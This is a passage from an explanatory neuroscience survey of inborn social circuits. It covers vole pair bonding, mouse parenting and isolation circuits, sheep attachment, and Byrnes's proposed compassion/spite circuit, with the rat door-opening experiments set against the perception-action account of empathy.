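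The human brain shows a similar pattern. Kimberly Siletti of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues examined more than three million nuclei from about 100 sites in three postmortem brains. They grouped the cells into 461 clusters and divided those into 3,313 subclusters, according to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*. One large family of neurons, mostly from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, was so varied that its members were scattered across the plot of the data, so the team named them "splatter neurons". They made up about 9 percent of the cells but more than a third of the subclusters. In Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), Siletti says the team was "a bit surprised" by the variety in the brainstem.

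### What a count of types can show

In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone takes the mouse results as support for Byrnes's division of the brain. He reasons that a learning system needs only a generic scaffold and a rule for filling in the details, while the system that trains it has to contain a lot of specific information about what matters to the species. He therefore thinks much of evolution's innovation went into the hypothalamus and brainstem.

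Inborn circuits probably need many cell types. For genes to connect one small group of neurons to another, the growing fibres must recognise their targets, usually by distinctive molecules on the target cells. A learning system can start with less precise connections and adjust them later. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which are all in Byrnes's learning subsystem, have relatively few cell types for their size.

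But the number of types depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the cells. Siletti's data contain 461 types at one level of division and 3,313 at a finer one. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how successive studies classified one group of inhibitory neurons in the cortex. An early study divided them into three types and another into six, and the number kept doubling or tripling from one study to the next.

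Yao and colleagues also found that cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are more alike than those in the cortex, so a count that gave more weight to larger differences would narrow the gap in numbers between these structures and the cortex. Their totals are also high because they combine many small regions, each with its own cells. A single cortical area contains more types than many of these regions.

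Even a perfect count of cell types wouldn't measure how much behaviour is inborn. Most of what the roundworm *C. elegans* does is inborn, yet it has only about 118 types of neuron, fewer than a mouse's cortex has. Many of the types in the brainstem probably serve breathing, swallowing, blood pressure and eye movements, and the atlases can't show how many are involved in social behaviour.

Yao and colleagues also identified 26 cell types whose cells came mostly or entirely from one sex. Most of these types were in the hypothalamus, the hindbrain, part of the amygdala and a neighbouring structure, and apparently not in the cortex. Male and female mice differ in how they mate, fight and care for pups, and at least some of those differences are inborn. These cells are therefore where Marblestone's reading would predict, although nobody has shown what most of them do.

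### How different are areas of the human cortex?

The other half of the hypothesis concerns the cortex. In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Jorstad, Close and colleagues compared eight cortical areas, including the primary areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement and two areas towards the front. They sorted more than 1.1 million nuclei from five people into 24 broad kinds of cell and found all 24 in every area. Even the motor cortex, which has no distinct fourth layer under a microscope, contained the neurons typical of that layer.

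The proportions of each kind of neuron differed a great deal between areas. Neurons typical of the fourth layer made up about 3 percent of excitatory neurons in one area and 30 percent in another. The share of fifth-layer neurons that send signals out of the cortex to structures such as the brainstem ranged from about 0.1 to 5 percent, and was generally higher towards the front. Neurons of the same kind also used somewhat different genes in different areas, especially excitatory neurons. Most of these differences were gradual, so neighbouring areas resembled each other most.

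The primary visual cortex was again the exception, as it had been when Rockel and colleagues counted neurons in 1980. It had several types of neuron that the other areas lacked, and its ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons was more than twice theirs. On present evidence, it is the best candidate for an area with its own algorithm. A separate algorithm there would be a problem for strict uniformity, but it wouldn't help explain guilt or friendship.

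The human atlas did show one unusual type of output neuron mainly in two areas researchers often associate with emotion, the anterior cingulate cortex and the frontal insula. These cells had chemical markers of von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that some scientists have linked to social feelings. Genes could in principle connect a chemically marked group like this directly to circuits below the cortex. But nobody has shown that von Economo neurons have an inborn social function.

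Some differences between areas appear well before birth. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) mapped more than 18 million cells from fetal cortex. Most areas changed gradually into the next, but a sharp border already separated the primary and secondary visual areas by the twentieth week of pregnancy. *Cortical Cartography* (2021) describes earlier studies in which cortical areas differed more during development than in adults, except for the primary visual cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex, which remained distinct.

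This pattern fits the idea that genes mark areas early, mainly so that the right fibres connect to them. But a temporary difference could also leave behind circuits that learn differently. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (2026) measures which genes are active and which stretches of DNA are accessible in nine cortical areas, to look further into the causes.

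None of these studies measures how synapses change. If the prefrontal cortex had less of the enzyme CaMKII than the visual cortex, for example, that would suggest that O'Reilly's learning rule has a different setting there. Only experiments on the synapses could show whether the rule itself was different. The atlases therefore make it less likely that the cortex is a collection of completely unrelated modules, but they can't establish that its areas share a common algorithm.

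### Voles that stay with their mates

To find out what circuits below the cortex contribute to a social motive, researchers have to alter them and observe the effects. They have done this most thoroughly for attachment, often in prairie voles, small rodents from the grasslands of North America. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, which *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* (2024) defines by four behaviours: preferring the partner's company, attacking strangers, mating mostly but not only with the partner, and becoming distressed when separated from the partner.

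The closely related montane vole doesn't form such bonds. In 1992 Thomas Insel and Lawrence Shapiro found that the two species have receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals within the brain, in different places. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* (2026), prairie voles have more of them in areas involved in reward, such as the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, while montane voles have more in areas that control inborn sexual behaviour, including part of the hypothalamus.

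This suggested that evolution could produce a new social motive by changing where a receptor appears. The genes wouldn't need to contain any information about what a partner is.

In the standard three-hour test for a bond, a vole can move freely between its partner, tethered at one end of the apparatus, and a stranger tethered at the other. A bonded vole spends most of its huddling time with its partner. Females normally develop this preference after mating, or after about a day with a male without mating.

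*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (2026) summarises experiments that changed the hormone signals directly. Females whose ovaries had been removed came to prefer a familiar male over a stranger when researchers infused oxytocin into their brains, but not when the infusion also contained a drug that blocks oxytocin's receptors. In males, the related hormone vasopressin seemed to matter more. In 1993 James Winslow and colleagues reported that blocking one of its receptors before mating prevented males from preferring their partner or attacking strangers. Infusing vasopressin produced both behaviours in males that had not mated.

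In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to one reward area in male meadow voles, which don't usually bond. Unlike untreated males, the treated males preferred their partners to strangers. This single-gene change must have worked by altering how an existing system responded, since meadow voles could presumably already tell one female from another.

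### Bonding without the oxytocin receptor

By the 2010s many researchers considered oxytocin essential to pair bonding. Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and colleagues tested this by using CRISPR gene editing to breed prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and published the result in 2023. After a week with a partner of the opposite sex, both males and females still preferred that partner to a stranger. They could also raise young. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, from the same group, calls the finding surprising.

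The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the drug experiments, for three reasons:

- The edited voles had lacked the receptor all their lives, so their brains may have developed another way to bond. A drug given to an adult leaves no time for this.
- Drugs are often less precise than gene editing. A drug meant for the oxytocin receptor may also affect vasopressin receptors, which the edited voles still had.
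- A week together may be long enough to hide a difference in how quickly bonds form.

Friendships between voles of the same sex provide some evidence for the last explanation. In 2025 Annaliese Beery and colleagues reported that normal prairie voles preferred a companion after about a day together, but voles without the oxytocin receptor took up to a week. The edited voles also lost track of their companions more easily in a larger group. Oxytocin may therefore make attachment faster and more selective without being essential for it.

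*Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* (2025) describes a way to test the first explanation. It uses a virus to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in adult neurons without cutting their DNA. Researchers could turn down the receptor's gene in voles that had grown up with the receptor. If those voles failed to bond, the gene-edited voles had probably compensated during development.

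### Parenting in mice

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has studied care for the young in more detail, focusing on the preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus, where some neurons produce a small protein called galanin. In 2014 the group reported that destroying many of these neurons made mice of both sexes worse parents. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. When the researchers made the galanin neurons in such males sensitive to light and switched them on with light, the males groomed the pups instead of attacking them.

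Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues traced where these neurons send their signals. In 2018 they reported that largely separate groups of galanin neurons connect to different parts of the brain. The researchers then used light to activate one group's connections at a time:

| Where the connections lead | Effect of activating them |
|---|---|
| The periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain that helps produce inborn behaviour | Mice groomed pups more, and males attacked them less |
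| The ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons | Mice crossed a barrier to reach pups more often, but didn't handle them more |
| The medial amygdala, which responds to the smell of other mice | Mice spent less time with other adults |

Experimenters can therefore change components of parental care separately, including the wish to reach a pup and the act of looking after it. The wish is particularly relevant here because it involves a hypothalamic circuit influencing a reward system, which could then help the animal learn new ways to reach its pups.

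But mice are a poor guide to love for a particular child. A mouse mother will usually retrieve and nurse other females' pups as well as her own, so her circuit only has to detect a pup, and general cues such as smell, touch and high-pitched calls are enough.

### The need for company

In 2025 Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues described a related circuit in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. They isolated mice for several days and then reunited them with others. The mice interacted much more than usual at first, then gradually less. The researchers compared this with hunger, in which an animal that has missed meals eats more until it is full. The effect was strong in one common laboratory strain and moderate in another, which suggests that genes affect how much a mouse needs company.

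The team found two groups of neurons in the preoptic area. One was active while a mouse was alone, and the other became active when the mouse met another. Activating the first group made mice seek more contact and avoid places where they had received the stimulation, which suggests the state was unpleasant. Activating the second group reduced their interest in company. The two groups are directly connected, so a reunion can help switch off the signal for isolation.

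The circuit detects company mainly by touch, a trigger that genes can specify, as they can sweetness. Mice that could see, hear and smell others through a divider, but couldn't touch them, still behaved as if they had been isolated. After isolation, mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, much as Harlow's infant monkeys preferred the cloth mother. Asterisk mentions another circuit, from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, that uses social contact to control mating.

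However, people can feel lonely in a crowd, or less lonely after a phone call. The mouse circuit doesn't explain either case. Something would have to connect it to learned knowledge about who cares about whom.

### Becoming attached to one individual

Sheep are one of the clearest examples of how an inborn circuit can come to favour one individual. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within a couple of hours of giving birth, and afterwards butts other lambs away from her udder. In 1983 Barry Keverne and colleagues showed that stretching of the birth canal is an important trigger for this bond. When they stretched the birth canal by hand for a few minutes in ewes that had already bonded with their own lambs, many accepted a strange lamb too.

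The stretching releases oxytocin and other signals in the ewe's brain. In 1992 Keith Kendrick, Keverne and colleagues recorded neurons in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. Before the birth these neurons responded mainly to other smells, such as food. Afterwards many responded to the smell of lambs, and some of these responded most strongly to the ewe's own lamb. The genes open a period of learning when a lamb is almost certain to be nearby, but they don't specify that lamb's smell.

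This resembles the time window for imprinting, except that an event opens it instead of the animal's age. Mating could open such a window in a pair of voles. A window opened by an event would also remove one difficulty with using time windows to explain human love, which is that people fall in love long after infancy.

Bonding also requires the brain to remember who the other animal is. In 2016 Teruhiro Okuyama, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues found neurons in part of the mouse hippocampus that responded more to a familiar mouse than to a stranger. They activated these neurons with light while giving the animal either cocaine or an electric shock. Animals given cocaine later sought out the familiar mouse, and those given shocks avoided it, even though that mouse had not been present during the treatment. The brain can therefore link reward or punishment to its memory of an individual.

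Researchers have found part of this process in voles:

- Elizabeth Amadei, Robert Liu and colleagues (2017) placed female prairie voles near a male but did not let them mate. They used light to stimulate a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens in a slow rhythm. The females later tended to prefer that male to a stranger.
- Jennifer Scribner, Zoe Donaldson and colleagues (2020) recorded individual neurons in the nucleus accumbens. Different groups of neurons were active when a vole approached its partner and when it approached a stranger. The partner group grew after the bond formed, and voles with a larger difference between the two groups had stronger preferences.
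- Donaldson's laboratory reported in 2024 that more dopamine was released in the accumbens when voles worked to reach their partner than when they worked to reach a stranger. After four weeks of separation, the difference had largely disappeared.

These results suggest how the whole chain might work. Suppose a female vole mates with a male in the corner of a field:

1. Touch and mating activate inborn circuits, which cause the release of oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine.
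2. These signals reach the nucleus accumbens and other reward areas, where genes have placed the receptors.
3. At the same time, neurons in her hippocampus and smell areas represent this particular male.
4. The connections from those neurons to the reward areas become stronger.
5. The next morning, his smell alone activates the reward areas, and she goes to him and huddles.

Byrnes's short-term predictor has the same basic structure. The neurons that represent the male supply the context, and the inborn response to mating supplies the ground truth.

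The fourth step is the main gap. Nobody has followed the neurons that represent one partner from the hippocampus to the accumbens and shown that their connections strengthen as the bond forms. The recordings also compared partners with strangers, so they can't fully separate attachment from familiarity. A better comparison would be a vole of the opposite sex that the animal had lived with but not bonded with.

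It is also unclear how the learned preference gets back to the hypothalamus. The accumbens could make a vole approach its partner without sending the hypothalamus a signal identifying the partner, but attacks on strangers and distress at separation probably need such a signal. Scribner's neurons show only that the partner has a special effect somewhere in the learning subsystem. Byrnes's later account of sympathy, which relies on an inborn signal that marks someone as a friend or an enemy, would also need the connection to the hypothalamus.

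Finally, voles don't show whether a thought can start the process. A vole without its partner may be distressed because it misses the partner or because, like Dulac's isolated mice, it lacks warm contact. Someone who reads in a letter that their husband has been injured needs no smell or touch to feel afraid for him.

### Human infants and adults

Experiments on rats may be the best guide to how human infants become attached. Regina Sullivan and her colleagues have found that rat pups in their first nine or ten days come to like almost any smell that accompanies stroking, because touch causes a large release of noradrenaline, a chemical signal, in the olfactory bulb. They can even come to like a smell that accompanies a mild electric shock. This makes sense for an animal that can't leave its mother even when she is rough. Older pups learn to avoid a smell that accompanies a shock.

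Human babies also learn early who their mother is. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let babies less than three days old control a recording by changing how they sucked on a dummy. The babies tended to choose their mother's voice over another woman's. They had probably learned it in the womb, where the voice they heard most regularly was nearly always hers. So in humans too, genes may direct attachment to one person through the timing of learning, but nobody has traced the circuits that would make the mother's voice comforting.

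The evidence about hormones in human adults is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence in voles. Dirk Scheele and colleagues (2013) gave 40 men in relationships a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. With oxytocin, the men rated their partner's face as more attractive and showed more activity in reward areas when they saw it. Oxytocin did not have this effect for the faces of other women they knew. In 2008 Hasse Walum and colleagues studied a variant near the gene for a vasopressin receptor in several hundred Swedish men. Of the men with two copies of the variant, 34 percent reported a recent marital crisis or threat of divorce, compared with 15 percent of those with none. Many single-gene findings have not held up in larger samples, so this one is uncertain.

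Oxytocin sprays have also had disappointing results as a treatment. In 2021 Linmarie Sikich and colleagues reported a trial in which 290 autistic children and teenagers received either oxytocin or a placebo every day for 24 weeks. Oxytocin improved their social behaviour no more than the placebo did. The result doesn't rule out a role for oxytocin in human attachment, because it is uncertain how much of the spray reaches the relevant parts of the brain, and autism is not a failure to form attachments.

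People also become attached without the triggers found in sheep and voles. Adoptive parents can love a child they did not give birth to, and people can become close friends without having sex. Human attachment must therefore have other triggers, such as holding a child or spending time together, or be able to start from what one person has learned about another.

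## A proposed circuit for sympathy and spite, 2024 to 2026

A woman who reads in a letter that her husband has broken his leg may wince, even though she can't see or hear anyone in pain. Circuits below the cortex can't process written language, so they must receive some other signal that a person she loves is hurt. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (November 2024), which he calls a sketch, Byrnes suggested how this might work.

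Byrnes's earlier work had left two problems open. His 2019 account included no way for inborn circuits to detect whose anger the cortex was representing, and his later theory of predictors implied that people would learn to stop minding each other's losses. Earlier in 2024, he tried to solve the first problem using the direction of a person's attention in space (*Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*). He has since called that attempt wrong.

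### From a face to somebody else's feeling

The first of the sketch's four ingredients is a set of inborn detectors for other members of the species. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have them, because nearly all animals mate with, fight, feed or huddle with their own kind and treat other things differently. In people, the detectors might respond to faces, voices, touch and the way a human walks. He proposes that they all trigger one fast, involuntary reaction that turns attention to the other person. The 2024 text calls this a "thinking of a conspecific" flag. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint revised in May 2026, renames it the *social attention reflex*, by analogy with the startle reflex.

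The second ingredient is the short-term predictor. One such predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany the social attention reflex and can then trigger the reflex without a face or a voice, so reading a letter could set it off.

The third is control over attention and learning. A man on a train can picture his kitchen while facing a field, because the parts of his visual cortex that form the picture temporarily don't have to match the input from his eyes. If a spider drops onto his sleeve, an inborn reflex pulls his attention to it, and those areas have to match that input again. Byrnes thinks attention to the body's own signals, such as warmth, pain or a racing heart, works the same way. He also supposes that inborn circuits can raise or lower a predictor's learning rate, so certain predictors would learn only while a person is attending to their own body.

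The fourth ingredient is a brief turning *away* from the body. Suppose a girl's brother walks in smiling:

1. On many earlier occasions the girl has been happy and has noticed how she felt. Her cortex had a pattern for pleasure active while her inborn circuits were signalling pleasure, and a predictor learned that the two go together.
2. Her cortex has also learned that pleasure goes with smiling.
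3. Her brother's face now triggers the social attention reflex. Her attention goes to him and leaves her own body for a fraction of a second, so her cortical pattern for pleasure no longer has to match her own state.
4. His smile activates that pattern through the association from the second step, and the predictor responds as it would to her own pleasure.
5. Because the reflex is active, her inborn circuits treat the predictor's signal as news about *him*. The predictor's learning rate is zero at that moment, so it doesn't matter that she herself is in a bad mood.

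The last step is meant to keep sympathy from wearing off. Suppose a predictor of distress gives the cortical pattern for distress a weight of 0.8, and her brother cries five times while she is fine. Under the learning rule from the spider example, with a rate of 0.4, the weight would fall to 0.48 after the first time and to about 0.06 after the fifth. With a rate of zero, it would stay at 0.8.

The girl needs only a learned association between how her brother looks and an idea of a feeling, so she doesn't have to take his point of view. The mechanism works only for feelings, because her inborn circuits have signals for pain, warmth and arousal. She can work out that her brother is looking at a saxophone, but those circuits have no signal for saxophones. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can't react directly to what another person sees or thinks.

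The detectors' crudeness matters less here than it might have. If newborns' inborn detector responds to any top-heavy pattern, a cupboard with two knobs above a keyhole might trigger the reflex. But the reflex would have no further effect, because the girl's cortex has no basis for associating the cupboard with pleasure or pain.

The second step needs more explanation than it gets. A child can feel her own smile but can't see it, so she has to learn that the feeling matches the expression she sees on her brother's face. She could learn this from parents who smile back at her, from mirrors or from words. A reader suggested to Byrnes that inborn circuits might recognise facial expressions directly. He thinks such circuits play at most a small part, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

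There is some evidence that people use overlapping parts of the brain for their own feelings and for other people's. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned women while either they or their partners received a painful shock to the hand, and parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. But in 2016 Anjali Krishnan, Tor Wager and colleagues found that the detailed patterns of activity differed between felt pain and pain seen in pictures. Byrnes's proposal requires only a partial overlap, like that between the thoughts "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", and brain scans are too coarse to rule that out.

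The turning away from the body has less support. In 2014 Matias Baltazar and colleagues showed people a face that looked either straight at them or to one side, then an emotional picture, and asked them to rate how strongly their bodies had reacted. The ratings better matched how much their skin had sweated when the face had looked straight at them. Eye contact therefore seems to make people more aware of their bodies. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because the gap he proposes lasts a fraction of a second and the ratings came later, but one wouldn't have expected it from his account.

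Introspection can't settle it either, because people miss a great deal without realizing it. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Byrnes cites such findings to warn readers not to trust their impression that they feel their bodies all the time.

### The spider on the exercise bike

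In a later published exchange with Byrnes, a critic doubted that attention is selective enough for the third ingredient. The critic argued that when a person sees a spider, their cortex also represents the dark corner, the companion standing there and perhaps the feel of a jumper, so fear should attach to all of them. Byrnes answered that attention shifts about ten times a second, and that the reflex ensures the person is mostly thinking about the spider when the predictor learns.

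The critic then made the example harder by supposing that a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a basement. The person must be attending to the bike too, yet nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes.

Byrnes conceded the first half of this and disputed the second. He thinks the person does learn something about the bike, but too little to notice. Suppose five cortical signals are active when the spider lands, one each for the spider, exercise bikes in general, this bike, this basement and dim light. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an actual arousal of 1, each gets a weight of 0.1. The same bike in the same dim basement then produces an arousal of 0.4. A different bike in a bright gym produces only 0.1, which the person may well not feel and which a few uneventful visits to the gym would remove. If spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, the weight for bikes in general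 would keep growing while the others mostly would not.

This is a good answer, and it matches the way people feel uneasy in a place where they were once frightened. It relies less on attention and more on repetition than Byrnes suggested in the 2024 text. He argued there that without the reflex, someone daydreaming about a pop star when a spider appeared would learn to fear the pop star. He removed the example in the 2026 revision. He still thinks the problem is real, but says he had described it poorly and partly wrongly.

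### Friend, enemy and boss

With another person's apparent pleasure or displeasure available below the cortex, Byrnes can build what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. It changes valence, or how good or bad the current thought seems, and it depends on three other quantities. He describes it in words and diagrams. The following formula restates his verbal account:

change in valence = gate × arousal × friend value × apparent feeling

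The gate is 1 when the social attention reflex is active and a feeling is represented, and 0 otherwise. Arousal is the brief jump in the observer's own alertness on noticing or thinking of the person, here from 0 to 1, and it reflects how much seems to be at stake. The friend value runs from −1 for a hated enemy to +1 for a dear friend. Apparent feeling runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. The numbers in these examples are invented:

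| Situation | Gate | Arousal | Friend value | Apparent feeling | Change in valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend is in pain | 1 | 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.36 |
| An enemy is in the same pain | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.36 |
| A neighbour is pleased | 1 | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.04 |
| A feared boss is pleased | 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.16 |
| The same boss is annoyed | 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.16 |

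The friend's pain is unpleasant to think about, and the enemy's is enjoyable. The worker likes his boss no better than his neighbour, but her moods matter to him four and a half times as much because more depends on her.

The boss example also shows why Byrnes wants two separate predictors of arousal. The worker can be terrified of his boss while she is completely relaxed. One predictor uses sights and sounds, and has learned that her footsteps mean trouble, so it raises the worker's own arousal. The other uses his ideas of bodily feelings, and during the social attention reflex its output indicates whether the boss seems tense. Only the first goes into the formula as arousal.

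If he fears her so much that he comes to hate her, the friend value turns negative, and her annoyance should please him by 0.16. But most people in that position dread her annoyance. Byrnes could say that the dread comes from outside this circuit, because the man also expects to be shouted at, and that it outweighs the small pleasure. That is plausible, but then we can learn little about this circuit from his total reaction.

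Simple multiplication also fails in other cases. Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant whatever the other person feels, as when someone is overwhelmed. If a stranger's friend value were exactly zero, the observer would feel nothing, yet people flinch when a stranger shuts his fingers in a car door. Either strangers must start with a friend value slightly above zero, or the flinch must come from another circuit.

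Much of this account depends on the friend value, which Byrnes says less about than any other part. He suggests that it rises when thoughts of someone coincide with good feelings. This needn't be circular, because the good feelings can start with something that isn't social, such as getting food from that person when hungry. Predictors would then attach the value to later thoughts of that person. He expects many other inborn circuits to affect the value and leaves them for later. How a signal for one individual would reach the hypothalamus is as uncertain here as it is in voles.

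### Ways to feel nothing

In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes divides the circuit's output according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the observer at the time:

| | The other person has something else in mind | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
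| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

All four are the same circuit firing in different circumstances. Sympathy reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. (Approval reward concerns what the friend feels about the observer, and Byrnes derives status-seeking from it.)

Sympathy often fails, and Byrnes lists five ways it can, which correspond closely to the terms of the formula. The gate stays shut if the observer isn't thinking about the sufferer, or is thinking about a deformity or a case number and so doesn't react to a person. The friend value may be negative. Arousal is low if the sufferer seems unimportant. The apparent feeling may also be wrong, because the circuit responds to how people seem to be doing.

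These failures aren't all accidental. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to a sympathetic observer, who can get relief by helping or by looking away. Someone who leaves a job with traumatised patients because it has worn her down is responding to the same signal as someone who stays late to comfort them. Byrnes asks why anybody keeps looking. He suggests that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back to what worries them, and that love and the wish for company are separate drives that also motivate them.

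A reader asked why the brain doesn't learn simply to believe that a miserable friend is fine, since that would feel better. Byrnes replied that the cortex forms beliefs by predicting what comes next rather than by reward, so a person who knows that Sally is miserable can't just decide to think that she is happy. People can try to change such a belief by avoiding the evidence or arguing themselves out of it, and sometimes it works.

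Another reader pointed to soldiers who feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that the friend value can flip within a second or two as attention moves between aspects of a person, and that nobody feels warmth and spite towards the same person at once. He may be right, but a value that can change sign that fast will fit almost any mixture of feelings. The reader proposed prompting people to admire and condemn the same person in quick alternation while measuring their facial muscles. Byrnes doubted that this would help, because he could imagine explaining either result.

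In the puzzle of the two cookies, the formula also has the awkward implication that if Alice is a friend, her delight at getting two should please the girl who got one. In 2019 Byrnes explained the girl's indignation as an inborn reaction to the difference between their pleasures. He no longer thinks that envy is a social instinct. In his current view, seeing Alice eat vividly reminds the girl of something she wants and can't have, which frustrates her in the same way as opening her lunch and finding no juice. Because Alice caused the frustration, her friend value drops, and the girl starts looking for a reason to blame her.

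This means the genes have to specify one fewer special-purpose rule. It also explains the grandmother with the present, since her grandchild may not want the present at all. It explains envy better than fairness, because the girl might be just as indignant about the cookies on her brother's behalf when she has had two herself.

### Rats that open doors

Byrnes looked for signs of such a circuit in other animals and cites two experiments on rats. Both follow from *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011). In that study, a free rat shared an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a narrow plastic tube. After several sessions the free rat learned to open the tube, but rats did not do this when the tube was empty or contained an object.

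Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, tested which trapped rats a free rat would release. The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawley males, and the trapped rats were either of the same strain or black-hooded Long-Evans rats. Each pair had a one-hour session daily for 12 days, and the trap's door opened only from the outside. A rat counted as an opener if it opened the door at least three times, including on two consecutive days.

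| Trapped rat | What the free rat knew | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| White cagemate | This individual | 6 of 8 |
| White stranger | Its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Hooded cagemate | This individual | 5 of 7 |
| Hooded stranger | No hooded rats | 4 of 16 |
| Hooded stranger | One other hooded rat, for about two weeks | 8 of 12 |
| Hooded stranger | Hooded foster family since birth | 5 of 8 |
| White stranger | Hooded foster family since birth | 1 of 8 |

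Altogether 34 of 47 rats freed a rat of a familiar strain, and 5 of 24 freed one of an unfamiliar strain. The most striking result came from the foster experiment, in which white rats raised among hooded ones ignored other white rats. The one exception was the only rat that had been around other white rats after his eyes opened and before the test. So genes don't determine which strain a rat helps, and two weeks with one individual are enough for a rat to help others that resemble it. A learned friend value that generalises would produce this pattern.

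Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that the free rats opened the door to end the other rat's distress, and call this a rodent form of empathy. Critics reply that opening the door usually also gives the free rat company, so the act alone doesn't show its motive. The 2011 study partly addresses this objection, because rats kept freeing cagemates even when a barrier separated the two afterwards. Some rats never opened the door, possibly out of fear. They spent less time near the tube and fought more with the other rat once it was out, so they may have disliked going near a strange animal.

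The second experiment involved no distress. In *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients* (2015), Cristina Márquez and colleagues put two rats in neighbouring T-shaped mazes. One rat controlled the doors and got the same amount of food whichever side it chose, but only one side also fed the second rat. The rats in control mostly chose the side that fed both, but only if the second rat could show which arm it wanted to enter.

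This detail may mean that the chooser grasped that its neighbour wanted food, or that the neighbour's eager movements affected the chooser directly, as a simple cue, learned or inborn. A later thesis from Márquez's laboratory, Gachomba's *Multimodal cues displayed by submissive rats promote prosocial choices by dominants* (2023), also emphasises the recipient's signals.

Byrnes grants that neither experiment requires his circuit. Perhaps rats squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats find the squeak rewarding in itself. Rats do make high-pitched calls during play, and Jeffrey Burgdorf and colleagues reported in 2008 that rats will work to hear recordings of them. The 2014 results rule out the simplest version, in which a distress call makes any rat open any door, because the trapped rats' alarm calls did not differ between the familiar and unfamiliar conditions that the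 researchers recorded. They don't rule out a reaction to calls that grows stronger with familiarity. Such a reaction would keep the gate, the friend value and the arousal of Byrnes's formula but replace the apparent feeling with a sound, and it would not require turning away from the body.

Hernandez-Lallement et al. (2016) found that rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, one of the places where Byrnes puts his predictors, made fewer choices that fed a partner. This result is consistent with his account, but also with most others that give the amygdala a social role. As for spite, Byrnes found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike, as distinct from attacking it on sight.

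### The older account of empathy

The best-known theory in this area is the perception-action account, which Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal published in 2002. They proposed that when an observer attends to another individual's emotional state, the observer's own representations of that state automatically activate and prepare the matching bodily reactions, unless something inhibits them. On this account, a baby crying when it hears another baby cry is a basic case, and sympathy and helping build on the same process. The account predicts stronger empathy for individuals familiar or similar to the observer, as in the rats.

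In Byrnes's circuit, too, the observer uses the same concepts for their own feelings and the other person's, but doesn't need to end up in the matching state. The signal that passes the gate is information about someone else, and the friend value determines whether it feels good or bad. An enemy's pain can therefore be pleasant straight away. On the perception-action account, the observer should first share the pain, so something else has to suppress it and add the pleasure.

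In a second experiment, from 2006, Singer and colleagues had people play a money game against actors who played fairly or unfairly, then watch the actors receive painful shocks. When an unfair player was in pain, the men showed less activity in the areas that respond to other people's pain, and more in an area associated with reward. The reward response fits both accounts. Preston and de Waal can explain the drop in the pain areas more easily because they expect inhibition, whereas Byrnes's circuit must register the enemy's pain before it can produce pleasure at it. He could reply that activity in those areas reflects how unpleasant the observer finds the pain, and his formula predicts that this unpleasantness should fall.

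His account explains better than Preston and de Waal's why sympathy doesn't wear off, because theirs has no equivalent of his control over learning. In 2018 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested instead that everyday experience might maintain the association without any inborn reflex. People in a group often feel the same thing at the same time, as when a storm frightens a whole family, and adults imitate babies' expressions. If she is right, children who had rarely shared feelings with anyone would have weak emotional contagion, while Byrnes would expect them to develop it as long as they understood what other people felt.

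### Which parts anyone has found

Most of the circuit exists only on paper. Some of its components correspond to known structures, and for others Byrnes offers a guess:

| Component | Where Byrnes would look | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors for faces and voices | The superior and inferior colliculi, or a neighbouring nucleus | These areas process sights and sounds, but the evidence for an inborn face detector there is mostly indirect |
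| Social attention reflex | The preoptic area, or elsewhere in the hypothalamus | Hypothetical |
| Predictor that finds ideas of bodily feelings | The medial prefrontal, cingulate or insular cortex, among others | Hypothetical in this role |
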